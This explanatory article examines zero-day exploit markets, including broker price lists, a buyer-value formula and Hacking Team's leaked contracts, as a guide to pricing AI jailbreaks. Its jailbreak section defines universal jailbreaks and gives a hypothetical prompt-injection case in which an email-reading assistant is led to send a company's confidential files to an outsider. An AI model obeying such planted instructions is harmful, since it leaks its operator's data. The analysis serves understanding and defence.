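# What zero-day exploit prices say about the value of AI model jailbreaks

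## What is being priced, and for whom

A zero-day exploit is a way into software through a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Intelligence agencies, police forces, surveillance companies and criminals pay from a few thousand dollars to several million for one. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that make an AI model give help its developer has trained or filtered it to refuse, are sold in a newer market. Exploits and jailbreaks are both secrets that a buyer can use repeatedly, and both lose most of their value when the developer closes the gap. In both cases, the buyer usually has another way to get the same result. Buyers of exploits are rarely paying for the flaw itself, so whether exploit prices can help estimate what a jailbreak is worth depends on what those buyers are paying for.

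### From a flaw to a full chain

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit for breaking into iPhones that ran any version of iOS from 13.0, released in September 2019, to 17.2.1, released in December 2023.

A kit like this starts from vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let someone make a program do what its owner does not want. One of those in Coruna was in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability, and turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 exploits from a private research group, Ablon and Bogart (2017) asked practitioners what share of the bugs they trigger are useful for an attack, and the answers ranged from under 1 percent to 50 percent. A useful bug at first yields only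 a proof of concept that works on one version of the product. Making it reliable enough for a customer means covering every version and configuration a target might have, and some developers test each combination about a thousand times.

Taking over a phone usually takes more than one exploit. The browser runs inside a sandbox, which limits what its code can access, so an attacker who compromises the browser must still escape the sandbox and then gain control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. A set of exploits that does all of this is called a full chain. Coruna contained 23 exploits and five full chains, so for a buyer who wants access to phones it was closer to five products than to 23. Buyers pay extra for a zero-click, a chain that needs no action by the victim, not even a tap on a link.

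Ablon and Bogart call a vulnerability a zero-day for as long as no public patch exists. A stricter definition, a flaw the maker does not know about, is better for thinking about price, since a maker who knows can start on a fix. Once the flaw is public or the maker has patched it, an exploit for it becomes an n-day, useful only against devices whose owners have not yet updated. The Coruna kit contained exploits for two flaws that attackers had used as zero-days in Operation Triangulation, a campaign the security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023. Somebody still found the kit worth using in February 2025, when Google first saw it in use, although most of its flaws were years old by then. Apple has since fixed most of them, and possibly all, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*.

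### Makers, governments and criminals

The maker of a product buys knowledge of a flaw in order to fix it, usually through a bug bounty, a payment for a private report. Google alone paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, which *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites as a sign of what large defenders will spend. A proof of concept gives the maker enough evidence to act on, and the exploit's stealth and reliability in the field have no value to a buyer who intends to fix the flaw. Bounties may stay low partly because much of the harm that a fix prevents would have fallen on the maker's customers rather than the maker.

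Governments want access, so the same flaw is valuable to them only while its maker does not know about it. Some buy from exploit brokers, which buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Others buy finished spyware from surveillance vendors or deal with the researchers directly. A former broker told Ablon and Bogart that "there is no money or future in being a broker", but brokers were still advertising offers of several million dollars in 2024. These customers pay for a guarantee that the exploit works, often that nobody will notice it, and sometimes that nobody else has it. Some sellers lease their exploits instead, typically for about two years and to one customer, so the price covers a period of access.

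A government can also have an interest both in using a flaw and in getting it fixed. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* sets out how American agencies decide what to do with flaws they learn of. It gives priority to telling the maker unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. If an agency argues for keeping a flaw secret and is overruled, it loses its access when the maker fixes the flaw, which protects everyone who uses the product.

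Criminals want money, usually a little from each of many victims. They can do well with n-days because many people update late. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) describes exploit prices that start high and fall as vendors release patches and users apply them. It is less clear how these prices compare with what other buyers pay. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) found that prices in one criminal market were as high as or higher than those in legitimate vulnerability markets. Ablon and Bogart heard that an exploit for Adobe's Flash player sold to criminals for $30,000 to $50,000, while most exploits for government customers sold for $50,000 to $100,000. Both findings could hold if criminals pay more than software makers and governments pay more than criminals, but both rest on little data from a secretive trade.

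Google's researchers first saw the Coruna exploit kit in targeted operations by a customer of a surveillance vendor, according to a passage quoted by Daring Fireball (2026). A suspected Russian espionage group then used it against Ukrainians through websites they were likely to visit, and a financially motivated group operating from China later used it in broad campaigns. Nobody outside the trade knows how the kit passed from one user to the next, but The Hacker News (2026) takes the episode as evidence of an active second-hand market. Google's team recovered the complete kit only when the financially motivated group was using it at scale. Wide use exposes an exploit, so a buyer with many targets tends to have less time to reach them.

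### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and may add filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak bypasses these safeguards. Many jailbreaks work on only one question or phrasing. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable input or method that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. It is the closest equivalent to a full chain because its owner does not have to start again with each new request.

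Prompt injection sounds similar to jailbreaking but has a different victim. The attacker places hostile text where someone else's AI system will read it, so that the system acts for the attacker. For example, a company might let an AI assistant read its incoming mail and search its files. If an outsider emails instructions and the assistant treats them as legitimate, it may send confidential documents in its reply, harming the company even though the company did nothing wrong.

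The value of a jailbreak to an attacker depends on how many of his tasks the model would otherwise refuse and how much its help is worth on each. He is the model's own user and needs only one account, so additional subscribers to the service don't add to that value. For prompt injection, as for a phone exploit, every additional deployment is another possible victim, so the install base (the number of devices or deployments that run a product) sets an upper limit on what an attacker can reach.

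### A formula for what a buyer would pay

A single formula can cover both goods if it counts targets in one case and tasks in the other:

**V = min( n × b / (r + h), C )**

It is a simplification made for this reference, not an established model. V is the most a rational buyer would pay. The other terms are defined below.

- *n* is the number of targets or tasks the buyer wants per year and the exploit covers. This is the buyer's reach, and it is usually far smaller than the install base.
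- *b* is the benefit to the buyer of each one, in dollars.
- *r* is the yearly discount rate, which reflects that money next year is worth less than money now.
- *h* is the yearly rate at which the exploit stops working, whether because the maker patches the flaw, somebody else reports it or a new version removes it. An *h* of 0.5 means an average working life of two years.
- *C* is the replacement cost, what the buyer would pay to get the same result by the next cheapest route.

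The fraction n × b / (r + h) is the sum of the exploit's expected benefits, discounted to the present, from now into the indefinite future. The exploit brings in n × b a year for as long as it works. The chance that it still works after t years is e^(−ht), and discounting reduces the value of a dollar received then to e^(−rt). The formula requires *h* to stay constant. Ablon and Bogart found a roughly constant rate of 0.145 a year in their data, though with wide uncertainty for the later years, and they used the same exponential curve to estimate how long exploits last.

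A police agency that wants to get into 20 phones a year and values each at $50,000 would gain $1 million a year from an exploit. With a discount rate of 10 percent and an *h* of 0.4, that stream is worth $1 million / 0.5, or $2 million. If another vendor offers equivalent access for $1.5 million, the agency should pay no more than that. If the only alternative costs $3 million, its limit is still $2 million. If Apple gets better at finding such flaws and *h* rises to 0.9, the value halves to $1 million. The number of iPhones in the world matters only indirectly, because a suspect is more likely to be carrying a popular phone.

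A criminal group with the same chain might rob 20,000 phone owners a year of $40 each. It would reach a thousand times as many people as the police agency, and its yearly benefit would be $800,000, not far short of the agency's. But use on that scale attracts attention, which shortens the chain's life. If the chain lasts about three months on average, *h* is close to 3.9, and with the same discount rate the group should pay at most $200,000, a tenth of what the chain was worth to the agency. The discount rate hardly affects this limit when the chain's life is so short.

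Replacement cost is the hardest term to estimate. Ablon and Bogart put the labor in an average exploit at about $30,000, assuming a month to find a flaw, 22 days to write the exploit, and a developer paid $150,000 a year plus overhead. That can't be the full cost of a substitute, or nobody would pay a million dollars for an exploit. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that the estimate leaves out failed searches, and one group told them it had been looking at a single product for 18 months. A buyer who needs access next week can't wait that long. The next cheapest route need not be an exploit, though. Pesoli and colleagues point out that someone who wants to compromise a software supplier may find it cheaper and more reliable to buy stolen passwords, bribe an employee or set up a fake company. For a jailbreak, the substitute might be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside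 its developer's control.

The formula treats an exploit as fully working until it suddenly stops, but Coruna shows that an n-day can keep some value for years. It also treats *n* and *h* as independent, although they had to change together in the criminal example.

### Two published models

Pesoli and colleagues write the price of a security product as P = f(U, S, X, R, A), where U is its utility to the buyer, S its scarcity, X its exclusivity and operational constraints, R the legal and disclosure risk, and A the available substitutes. In the simpler formula, utility corresponds to n × b. Substitutes correspond to *C*, and so in large part does scarcity, since scarce goods cost a lot to replace. Exclusivity enters only through *h*, on the assumption that an exploit with fewer holders stays secret longer. The simpler formula leaves out legal risk, which matters to buyers and sellers who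 could go to prison. Pesoli and colleagues' equation is more general, but they never specify *f*, so it lists the factors that affect price without producing a dollar figure. They decline to infer private exploit prices from it.

Guo, Hata and Babar (2020), in *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits*, take the seller's side and treat an exploit as information. A seller can sell it to many buyers, but only until the software's maker buys it and fixes the flaw, making it useless to the other buyers. Buyers who see the details before paying can leave without buying, while those who don't see them can't tell whether they already have the exploit. They propose showing all the details to all the offenders (their word for buyers who mean to use the exploit), then holding an auction over the date on which the maker finds out. Offenders pay to delay disclosure, the maker pays to bring it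 forward, and the threat of early disclosure stops the offenders from bidding nothing.

In the simplest version of the model, an exploit's value to an offender at any moment is the number of users he can attack multiplied by what each is worth to him, which is the same as n × b. Guo and colleagues apply the model to a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, using prices of $80,000 to $200,000 from offensive buyers, reported in 2012, and $500 to $15,000 from Google's bounty program as of 2015. If the offender values the exploit at $150,000 over its whole life and the maker values an immediate fix at $10,000, the seller earns most by withholding the flaw from the maker for 97.5 percent of that life. The offender then pays about $102,400 and the maker about $219.

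In the auction, the seller decides when the exploit stops working, whereas *h* in the simpler formula stands for events outside the buyer's control. V is a ceiling for one buyer, so a seller with several customers might be paid several times, though each extra holder raises the risk of exposure and so lowers what the exploit is worth. Guo and colleagues also assume that an exploit becomes worthless as soon as a defender has it. That is a reasonable approximation for a browser that updates itself within days, but a poor one for the phones that Coruna was still breaking into.

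## The public price lists of exploit brokers

Most dollar figures people quote for zero-days come from price lists that brokers publish to attract sellers. The lists cover phones, browsers, web servers and office firewalls. Some of these products have billions of users and others only tens of thousands, so the lists allow a rough test of whether the number of users sets the price.

### The prices since 2012

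The journalist Andy Greenberg published an early price list in *Forbes* in March 2012, with prices from $5,000 to $30,000 for an exploit in Adobe Reader and from $100,000 to $250,000 for one in iOS. He assumed that the sale was exclusive, that the exploit worked on the newest version, and that nobody told the software's maker about the flaw. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled from news reports, leaks and court records, reproduces the whole list. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web*, an older, independent work, gives the same ranges for Windows, iOS, Android and Adobe Reader.

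Zerodium, which Chaouki Bekrar founded in 2015, was the first broker to publish its own prices. It became known that year for offering $1 million for a way into iOS. Fortune (2016) reported that the company had since halved the offer to $500,000, matching the price advertised by its rival Exodus. By August 2017 Zerodium was offering up to $1.5 million for a zero-click iPhone chain and $1 million for one that required the victim to act, according to Security Affairs' *Zerodium payouts for Messaging, Email App Exploits are $500,000*. In September 2019 it raised its Android price to $2.5 million, the most it ever publicly offered. ForkLog attributes Zerodium's decline to competitors with more money and to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the life of the exploits it bought.

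Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $3 million for a full exploit chain in 2019. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reported that Crowdfense's 2024 program had a total budget of $30 million and a top price of $9 million, for a zero-click chain that arrives by text message.

The table gives the maximum advertised price in US dollars, or the range where there was one. A dash marks a figure that is missing or not comparable.

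| Target | *Forbes*, 2012 | Zerodium, late 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS | 100,000–250,000 | 500,000 | 2 million | 3 million | 5–7 million |
| Android | 30,000–60,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 million | 3 million | 5 million |
| WhatsApp and iMessage | – | – | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 3–5 million |
| Chrome | 80,000–200,000 | 80,000 | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million (desktop), 2–3 million (phone) |
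| Safari | 60,000–150,000 | 80,000 | – | 500,000 (Mac) | 2.5–3.5 million (phone) |
| Windows | 60,000–120,000 | – | 1 million | – | 1 million |
| WordPress | – | – | 100,000 | – | 500,000 |
| Firewalls and routers | – | – | – | 100,000 or more | 50,000–100,000 |

The 2024 column mostly follows TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which lists Crowdfense's prices as of early 2026. SecurityWeek gives the same figures for iOS, Android and the browsers. The WhatsApp and iMessage prices come from Security Affairs. Several of the older entries are less certain. The 2015 column, Crowdfense's 2019 browser prices and Zerodium's January 2019 WordPress price come only from the AI-compiled collection. Zerodium's Windows price comes from its last known list. Crowdfense's 2019 router price comes only from GBHackers, which puts routers in a mixed group with prices up to $1.5 million.

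The exploits priced in each row also changed over time. Greenberg's 2012 conditions did not include a zero-click chain that survives a phone restart, which Zerodium required for its top Android price in 2019. Some of the price increase along each row therefore comes from brokers requiring more capable exploits.

Two offers were far above anything in the table. In September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its maximum for iOS and Android chains from $200,000 to $20 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. Its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, argued that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than they advertised and had not updated their lists. Crowdfense's increase the following spring fits his claim, although its new maximum was less than half of Operation Zero's. In August 2025 TechCrunch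 reported that Advanced Security Solutions, a new company in the Emirates, was also advertising $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone.

Operation Zero may since have lowered its offer. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* reports that Zelenyuk cut it to $2.5 million in August 2025, but the TechCrunch article it cites is about Advanced Security Solutions and does not mention a cut, so the change should be treated as unconfirmed. According to the same compilation, Operation Zero was offering up to $4 million in March 2025 for a full chain through the messaging app Telegram.

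### Do more users mean a higher price?

Install base should affect price only indirectly under the formula. If brokers' prices instead rose in proportion to install base, an exploit for a product with three times the users should cost about three times as much.

Prices for phone exploits have not been proportional to the number of devices in use. Apple counted 900 million iPhones in use in January 2019, and Google counted 2.5 billion active Android devices that May, 2.8 times as many. In 2015, Zerodium offered a fifth as much for Android exploits as for iOS exploits. In 2019 it offered more for Android, but only 1.25 times as much.

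The number of users explains the price of Windows exploits even less well. Microsoft reported 1.4 billion active devices on Windows 10 and 11 in January 2022, and Apple had reported a billion active iPhones a year before. Yet Crowdfense's 2024 price for a zero-click Windows chain was $1 million, at most a fifth of its iPhone price. Crowdfense also offered slightly more for Safari on a phone than for Chrome on a phone, though Chrome has far more users. It offered the same for WhatsApp as for iMessage, which only Apple's customers can use.

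Popularity seems to have some effect on price. Zerodium told researchers that its payments depended on the software's "popularity and security level" and on the quality of the exploit (Paganini, 2019, *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive*). Virus Bulletin's talk *Dark deals unveiling the underground market of exploits* lists how widespread a system is among several factors that set prices on criminal forums. Crowdfense offered $1.5 million for a full chain in desktop Chrome and $300,000 for one in Firefox, a far less popular browser. Chrome may also be harder to break, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from popularity.

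A larger install base most likely raises a broker's price by increasing the number of customers. A broker can sell one exploit to several agencies, and more agencies will have a target who uses Chrome than a target who uses Firefox. In *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (Connolly, Ptacek and Adrian, 2024), Dowd, who has sold exploits to governments for more than a decade, says that sellers can sometimes sell the same exploit to several agencies of one country, because the agencies don't want to reveal their methods even to each other. A broker with several customers can pay more for an exploit than any one of them would. But this effect soon stops, because once every agency that can afford an exploit has targets who use the product, another hundred million users bring in no new customers.

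Some prices also changed too fast for install base to explain. Zerodium halved its iOS offer within about a year, while the number of iPhones was growing. It temporarily tripled its WordPress price to $300,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offering $300,000 for WordPress Exploits*. That increase seems more likely to reflect a customer's immediate need than a change in how many websites use WordPress.

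Dowd uses Stagefright to show that a widespread flaw isn't necessarily a useful one. Stagefright was a set of flaws in Android's media software that made headlines in 2015 because they affected the overwhelming majority of Android phones. Commentators assumed the flaws must be worth a fortune. According to Dowd, leading public researchers worked on them for a long time without producing an exploit that worked remotely, quietly and reliably by multimedia message. The best public exploits went through the browser, and buyers already had browser exploits. To earn Zerodium's top price, a seller would also have needed a further exploit to take control of the phone. An agency could have used the flaws on very few phones without the owner noticing.

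### Why Android became more expensive than iOS

On September 3, 2019, Zerodium announced that, for the first time, it would pay more for Android exploits than for iOS exploits. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the computer emergency team for EU institutions, described a $500,000 fall in the price of a zero-click iOS chain. Zerodium's own announcement, which Paganini reproduced, mentions a cut only for one-click iOS exploits, which need the victim to tap something. On the AI-compiled list, the zero-click iOS price was $2 million in both January and September. Android therefore moved ahead because Zerodium raised its Android price, while cheaper kinds of iOS exploit fell in price.

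Bekrar explained the change by saying that Google and Samsung had improved Android's security so much that full chains had become very hard and slow to develop. According to a CERT-EU memo, he also said researchers were offering so many iOS exploits that the price of new ones was falling. The memo adds that Android 10 had just come out and that perhaps nobody had broken it yet.

Both of Bekrar's reasons work through *C*, the replacement cost. A broker with several working iOS chains loses little by turning down another, so he can offer less for it. If Android chains are rare, he has to pay enough to get someone to spend months on one. Pesoli and colleagues also say more generally that prices rise as platforms harden and can fall when a type of exploit is in oversupply. Difficulty raises the price by removing the cheaper alternatives that were holding it down, even though access to the phone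 is no more useful to the agency that buys it.

Max Smeets, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, also credited Android's improved security in Tech Monitor (2022), and added that the number of Android users had "increased massively". The growth in users explains less of the price rise, because Android phones had outnumbered iPhones for years while Android exploits sold for less, and the number of users grew gradually while Zerodium's price jumped.

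Android phones also differ by manufacturer. Dowd said buyers who are offered an Android chain first ask which phones it works on, since Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi phones differ. A buyer may not know which phone a target carries, and a failed attempt might freeze it and alert the owner. A chain for one manufacturer's phones also works against only some Android users. These differences probably kept Android prices low in the early lists, and they would also have made a chain that worked on most Android phones unusually scarce once brokers began asking for one.

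The people governments most want to spy on may carry iPhones more often than the general public does, which would give iOS a higher *n* for a government buyer despite its smaller install base. Price lists can't show this directly, but a leaked 2016 price list from the Israeli spyware company NSO Group suggests otherwise. NSO charged customers $650,000 to spy on ten phones, whether they ran iOS or Android. Less than a year earlier, Zerodium was offering five times as much for an iOS chain as for an Android one. If governments valued the two kinds of target equally, the gap in exploit prices must have come mainly from differences in supply. This evidence is thin, since NSO may have set a single price for simplicity.

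Zerodium's reversal also did not appear on the other lists. Crowdfense's 2019 maximum was the same for both systems, and by 2024 it was offering up to $7 million for iOS and $5 million for Android. The oversupply Bekrar described may have ended by then, or it may have reflected Zerodium's own stock rather than the whole market. The size of the jump is also uncertain, because the AI-compiled collection already lists Android at $2 million in January 2019, a figure no other source here confirms.

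### Cheap exploits for websites and firewalls

WordPress runs more than 40 percent of all websites, according to the survey company W3Techs. Crowdfense's price of $500,000 for a WordPress exploit is five times what Zerodium offered in January 2019, but still a tenth of the price of an Android chain. A large part of the reason is probably what each exploit gives an agency. Breaking into a website gets the agency whatever is on that server, and perhaps a way to attack its visitors, but usually not a particular person's messages, location and contacts, as a phone exploit does. An attacker who wants one website can also often get in more cheaply, through an outdated plug-in or a stolen password.

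An exploit for WordPress still costs twice as much as one for Microsoft Exchange, which Crowdfense prices at $250,000 even though an Exchange server holds an organization's entire email. Here the more widely used product does have the higher price. The brokers have never explained the difference, which could come from the number of customers, the difficulty of the exploit or both.

Exploits are cheaper still for edge devices, such as firewalls, VPN gateways and routers, which connect a private network to the internet. According to TrendAI, Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit that runs an attacker's code on a Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix or SonicWall device, $75,000 for Juniper and $50,000 for home brands such as Netgear and TP-Link. An archived list from Nvwa, a Chinese buying program, also shows much lower prices for edge device exploits than for computer and phone exploits.

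A small install base does not explain these prices either. Ivanti Connect Secure, a VPN gateway, has about 33,000 installations, mostly in companies and governments. Crowdfense lists Ivanti without a price, but at the $100,000 it offers for comparable devices, an exploit would cost about $3 per installation. At $7 million, an iPhone exploit costs less than a cent per iPhone. Home routers far outnumber corporate firewalls, but exploits for them sell for half as much.

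TrendAI argues that edge devices are underpriced for the access they provide. It compares broker prices with prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest whose organizers report the flaws to the products' makers. Crowdfense pays 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a phone chain but only two to five times the prize for a home router. TrendAI concludes that states favor edge devices because they can tolerate losing an exploit for one. TrendAI, a business unit of Trend Micro, sells security products and runs both Pwn2Own and a program that buys flaws to get them fixed, so it has an interest in persuading customers that these devices are in danger.

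The ratio it relies on is also weak evidence of underpricing, because it measures how much more a broker pays for a secret, finished exploit than a contest pays for a demonstration. That difference depends on how much extra work the exploit needs. A phone exploit chain, for example, has to escape a sandbox and keep working through updates. A firewall exploit can be very valuable to a spy, as TrendAI says, and still sell for little if other ways in are cheap.

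TrendAI's own account of Ivanti suggests that the other ways are cheap. Ivanti patched one serious flaw on February 11, 2025, and a group that TrendAI calls UNC5221 began exploiting it in mid-March. The group didn't need a zero-day because enough customers had not installed the patch. Attackers ran four major campaigns against the product within 18 months. When one exploit stops working and another turns up soon after, a buyer has little reason to pay millions for either.

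### Forty-four percent a year

*Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers*, a 2022 paper by Dellago, Simpson and Woods for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, found that brokers' advertised maximum prices rose about 44 percent a year, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. At that rate, prices double in a little under two years and multiply by 38 in a decade.

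Prices in the table rose at very different rates. From the top of the *Forbes* range in 2012 to Crowdfense's maximum in 2024, the iOS price rose 28-fold, or about 32 percent a year. Android rose 83-fold, or 45 percent a year, close to the rate the paper found. Windows and desktop Chrome rose by a little under 20 percent a year. Crowdfense's desktop Chrome price did not change between 2019 and 2024, and neither did Zerodium's top price between September 2019 and its last list. A single average rate hides these flat periods and the difference between phones and desktop computers. These calculations also compare *Forbes* estimates with a broker's offers, and the chains that brokers wanted in 2024 did more than the exploits on the 2012 list.

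Most commentators attribute the increase to exploits becoming harder to build. Security Affairs attributes Crowdfense's higher 2024 prices to better security by the makers. Dowd explained that phone makers have added sandboxes and other barriers over the past decade, so an exploit chain that once needed three parts may now need five, and the seller has to keep all of them working. If one part fails, the chain is useless until someone replaces that part. He argued that agencies don't stockpile dozens of exploits for one program because the upkeep would be enormous, and because a single security update can disable all of them if they share a technique.

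Exploits have also become shorter-lived, he said, because defenders catch more of them in use and makers release new protections more often. A higher *h* lowers the value of access, so this alone should have pushed prices down, but they rose. One explanation is that buyers used to pay much less than access was worth to them because they could get it cheaply in other ways, and those ways have been disappearing. Another is that access to a phone has become more valuable as people put more of their lives on it. The lists are consistent with either explanation, and probably both are true.

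Prices cannot keep rising with costs forever, though. Dowd had predicted since about 2018 that full chains would eventually cost more than $10 million, and he expected smaller agencies to drop out of that market. They might use n-days, ask a richer partner for help or settle for less than full control of the phone. Buyers want "an effect", he said, and the exploit is only a means to it. A buyer who can get the information he needs by copying one file will not pay for full control of the phone.

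### An offer is not a sale

A broker's price list shows what the broker says it might pay for an exploit that meets its highest requirements. SecurityWeek quotes Crowdfense's range as $10,000 to $9 million, depending on the submission, and the company considers only fully working exploits of top quality. Dowd said Zerodium's "up to" $2.5 million was for the best possible case, and that "nearly nothing they come across will actually live up to that". An Android exploit chain could be worth the maximum or nothing, he said, depending on which phones it covers, how reliably it works and whether the owner notices anything.

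A seller may not receive the full agreed price, because some buyers pay in installments and stop if the software's maker fixes the flaw. Tech Monitor reported that leaked records from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team show such installments.

Smeets told Tech Monitor that brokers have "beautiful price lists on their website" but that outsiders can hardly know what the brokers pay or manage to sell. A broker has to convince researchers that it has money and governments that it has exploits. A high published price helps with both, and it costs the broker nothing until somebody offers an exploit that the broker decides qualifies.

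Sale prices are rarer and tend to be much lower. The former manager of an American defense contractor received about $1.3 million for eight stolen exploits, which he sold to a Russian broker that Lawfare and others identify as Operation Zero. The AI-compiled collection divides Operation Zero's $20 million offer by the average of roughly $162,000 per exploit and concludes that the advertised price was 124 times the real one. That comparison is unfair because the $20 million was for a complete phone chain, while the eight exploits may have been single components. The same collection credits Dellago, Simpson and Woods with finding that sales close at 30 to 70 percent of the advertised maximum. That claim would need sales records, which brokers do not publish, so it deserves less confidence than the growth rate.

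The most extreme example of an unverifiable offer is from July 2026, when IRIS C2, which describes itself as a seller of offensive hacking tools in McLean, Virginia, was advertising payments of $10,000 to $7 million for zero-days on "all major platforms". The top figure is the same as Crowdfense's highest iPhone price. Krebs on Security (2026) traced the website to Calvexa Group, which has registered as a federal contractor but does not appear to hold any direct government contracts.

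The men behind it were Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, who had previously set up fake intelligence companies to spread false claims about public figures. Both pleaded guilty to a felony charge of telecommunications fraud in Ohio in 2022. Wohl told Krebs that Burkman was not involved in daily operations and that researchers regularly brought the company findings. He said it had about 40 employees, none of whom could mention the job on LinkedIn. He mentioned federal contracts several times but would not give details. He also said he had no formal training in computer science or security.

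Krebs did not establish whether IRIS C2 has ever bought an exploit. Because the secrecy Wohl cites is normal in the trade, a researcher with a working iPhone exploit chain would have had trouble telling from the website alone whether the $7 million existed. The same is true of any broker's list, so a large offer is at best weak evidence of what an exploit is worth. Comparisons between targets on one broker's list are more reliable than the dollar amounts, because exaggeration is more likely to inflate the whole list than to change its order.

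## Hacking Team's leaked exploit contracts

In July 2015, a leak revealed what Hacking Team had paid for exploits and on what terms. The Italian company, founded in 2003, sold spyware to governments and police forces, and exploits were one way to get it onto a target's computer or phone. On July 5, a large amount of the company's internal data appeared online, and a hacker known as Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility, according to Securelist's *The mysterious case of CVE-2016-0034*. WikiLeaks soon had more than one million of the company's emails in searchable form, according to *How spy agencies around the world used this company's software* (Vanian, 2015).

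*Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) reconstructs the company's negotiations with each exploit seller from the leaked emails. Hacking Team was an unusual buyer. Many vendors sold only to governments, so it bought mostly from small, little-known suppliers. Established vendors such as the French company VUPEN did make offers, but these were mostly for overpriced, second-rate exploits that weren't zero-days. An intelligence agency's emails might show higher prices for better exploits.

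Hacking Team also resold the exploits it bought. The Intercept (2015) listed customers in 35 countries, led by Mexico, Italy and Morocco, so a single exploit could serve many agencies.

The table shows the main negotiations. Tsyrklevich gives only one price for each of the Flash exploits, so their asking prices are blank.

| Exploit and seller | Date | Asking price | Agreed price | Exclusive? | Outcome |
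|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash 1, Toropov | October 2013 | – | $45,000 | No | Adobe patched the flaw in April 2015 |
| Flash 2, Toropov | January 2014 | – | $40,000 | No | Secret until the leak |
| Flash 3, Toropov | April 2015 | – | $39,000 | No | Patched within a month |
| Flash 4, Toropov | May 2015 | – | Free replacement | No | Secret until the leak |
| Adobe Reader, Netragard | June 2014 | $100,000 | $80,500 | Not stated | Patched in May 2015 |
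| Windows, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International | December 2013 | $150,000 | $95,000 | Yes | Apparently never bought |

### Vitaliy Toropov's Flash exploits

Vitaliy Toropov, a freelance exploit developer in Moscow, approached Hacking Team in October 2013 with exploits for several browser components. The company bought only the Flash exploits, which targeted Adobe's plug-in for video and animation. The first worked on both Windows and Mac, and Hacking Team was much happier with its quality than with what it had received from VUPEN.

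The second exploit used a flaw very similar to the first. Hacking Team worried that it would lose both purchases if Adobe found the second flaw while fixing the first. Toropov replied that in his experience Adobe never looked for similar flaws. Adobe fixed the first in April 2015 and did not find the second until the emails leaked.

Hacking Team bought the third exploit within days of losing the first, to have a spare. Adobe patched the third within a month, and Toropov replaced it for free.

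All of these sales were non-exclusive, and Toropov may have had other customers. In April 2014 the American broker Netragard offered its clients a Flash exploit with a description identical to his.

### Netragard's Adobe Reader exploit

Netragard, a security consultancy that also brokered exploits, claimed to sell only to buyers in the United States. Hacking Team bought through an American intermediary, with Netragard's knowledge. In an earlier negotiation, in March 2013, Netragard told Hacking Team that an offer of $50,000 to $70,000 for a different exploit "would be a slap in the face", according to Computing's *Murky trade in zero-day malware uncovered*.

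In June 2014 Hacking Team became interested in an exploit for Adobe Reader, the widely used PDF viewer. Netragard first asked for $100,000 and accepted $80,500. Tsyrklevich doesn't say whether the sale was exclusive, but Netragard's catalog that month listed the exploit at $90,000 on non-exclusive terms, which suggests it was not.

The price apparently did not include the component that escapes Reader's sandbox. Netragard sold that separately for roughly $90,000 to $120,000, more than Hacking Team paid for the Reader exploit itself.

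### A Windows exploit that apparently never sold

In December 2013 Hacking Team began negotiating with Vulnerabilities Brokerage International (VBI), a broker run by Dustin Trammell, for a Windows exploit. The exploit gives a program with limited rights control of the system, which lets an attacker escape a sandbox. VBI asked for $150,000 and came down to $95,000, including commission, for an exclusive sale.

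Tsyrklevich thinks the sale never happened. The emails about it stopped before testing began, and VBI's later catalogs still listed the exploit as available. The $95,000 is therefore weaker evidence than a payment, but stronger than an advertised price, because the buyer and seller had both accepted it in principle.

The figure is in line with other asking prices. Krebs on Security (2016) reported that in May 2016 a seller on a Russian-language crime forum was advertising the same class of Windows flaw for $90,000. COSEINC, a Singapore company, asked Hacking Team for about $360,000 for a flaw that served a similar purpose in Internet Explorer, a price Tsyrklevich calls exorbitant. Asking prices for roughly comparable components could therefore differ by a factor of four.

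### Payment in installments

A patch can make an exploit useless the day after the buyer pays for it, and nobody can predict when that will happen, so almost all of Hacking Team's deals split the payment. Toropov received $20,000 for the first Flash exploit at the start, $15,000 a month later and $10,000 the month after that, as long as nobody had patched the flaw. VBI would have received half of its $95,000 up front and the rest in four monthly payments. Netragard's contract split any price above $40,000 into payments of 50, 25 and 25 percent, and reduced the total in proportion if the flaw was patched before the last payment.

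If the first Flash exploit had stopped working within a month, Toropov would have lost $25,000 of his $45,000. VBI could have lost $47,500 in the same way. After the last payment, the buyer bore all the risk.

These terms cost the seller little when an exploit has a long expected life. If the average life were two years, Toropov's first exploit would have had a 96 percent chance of surviving one month and a 92 percent chance of surviving two, so he could expect to collect about $43,600, or 3 percent less than the full price. If the average life were three months, he could expect about $35,900, or 20 percent less.

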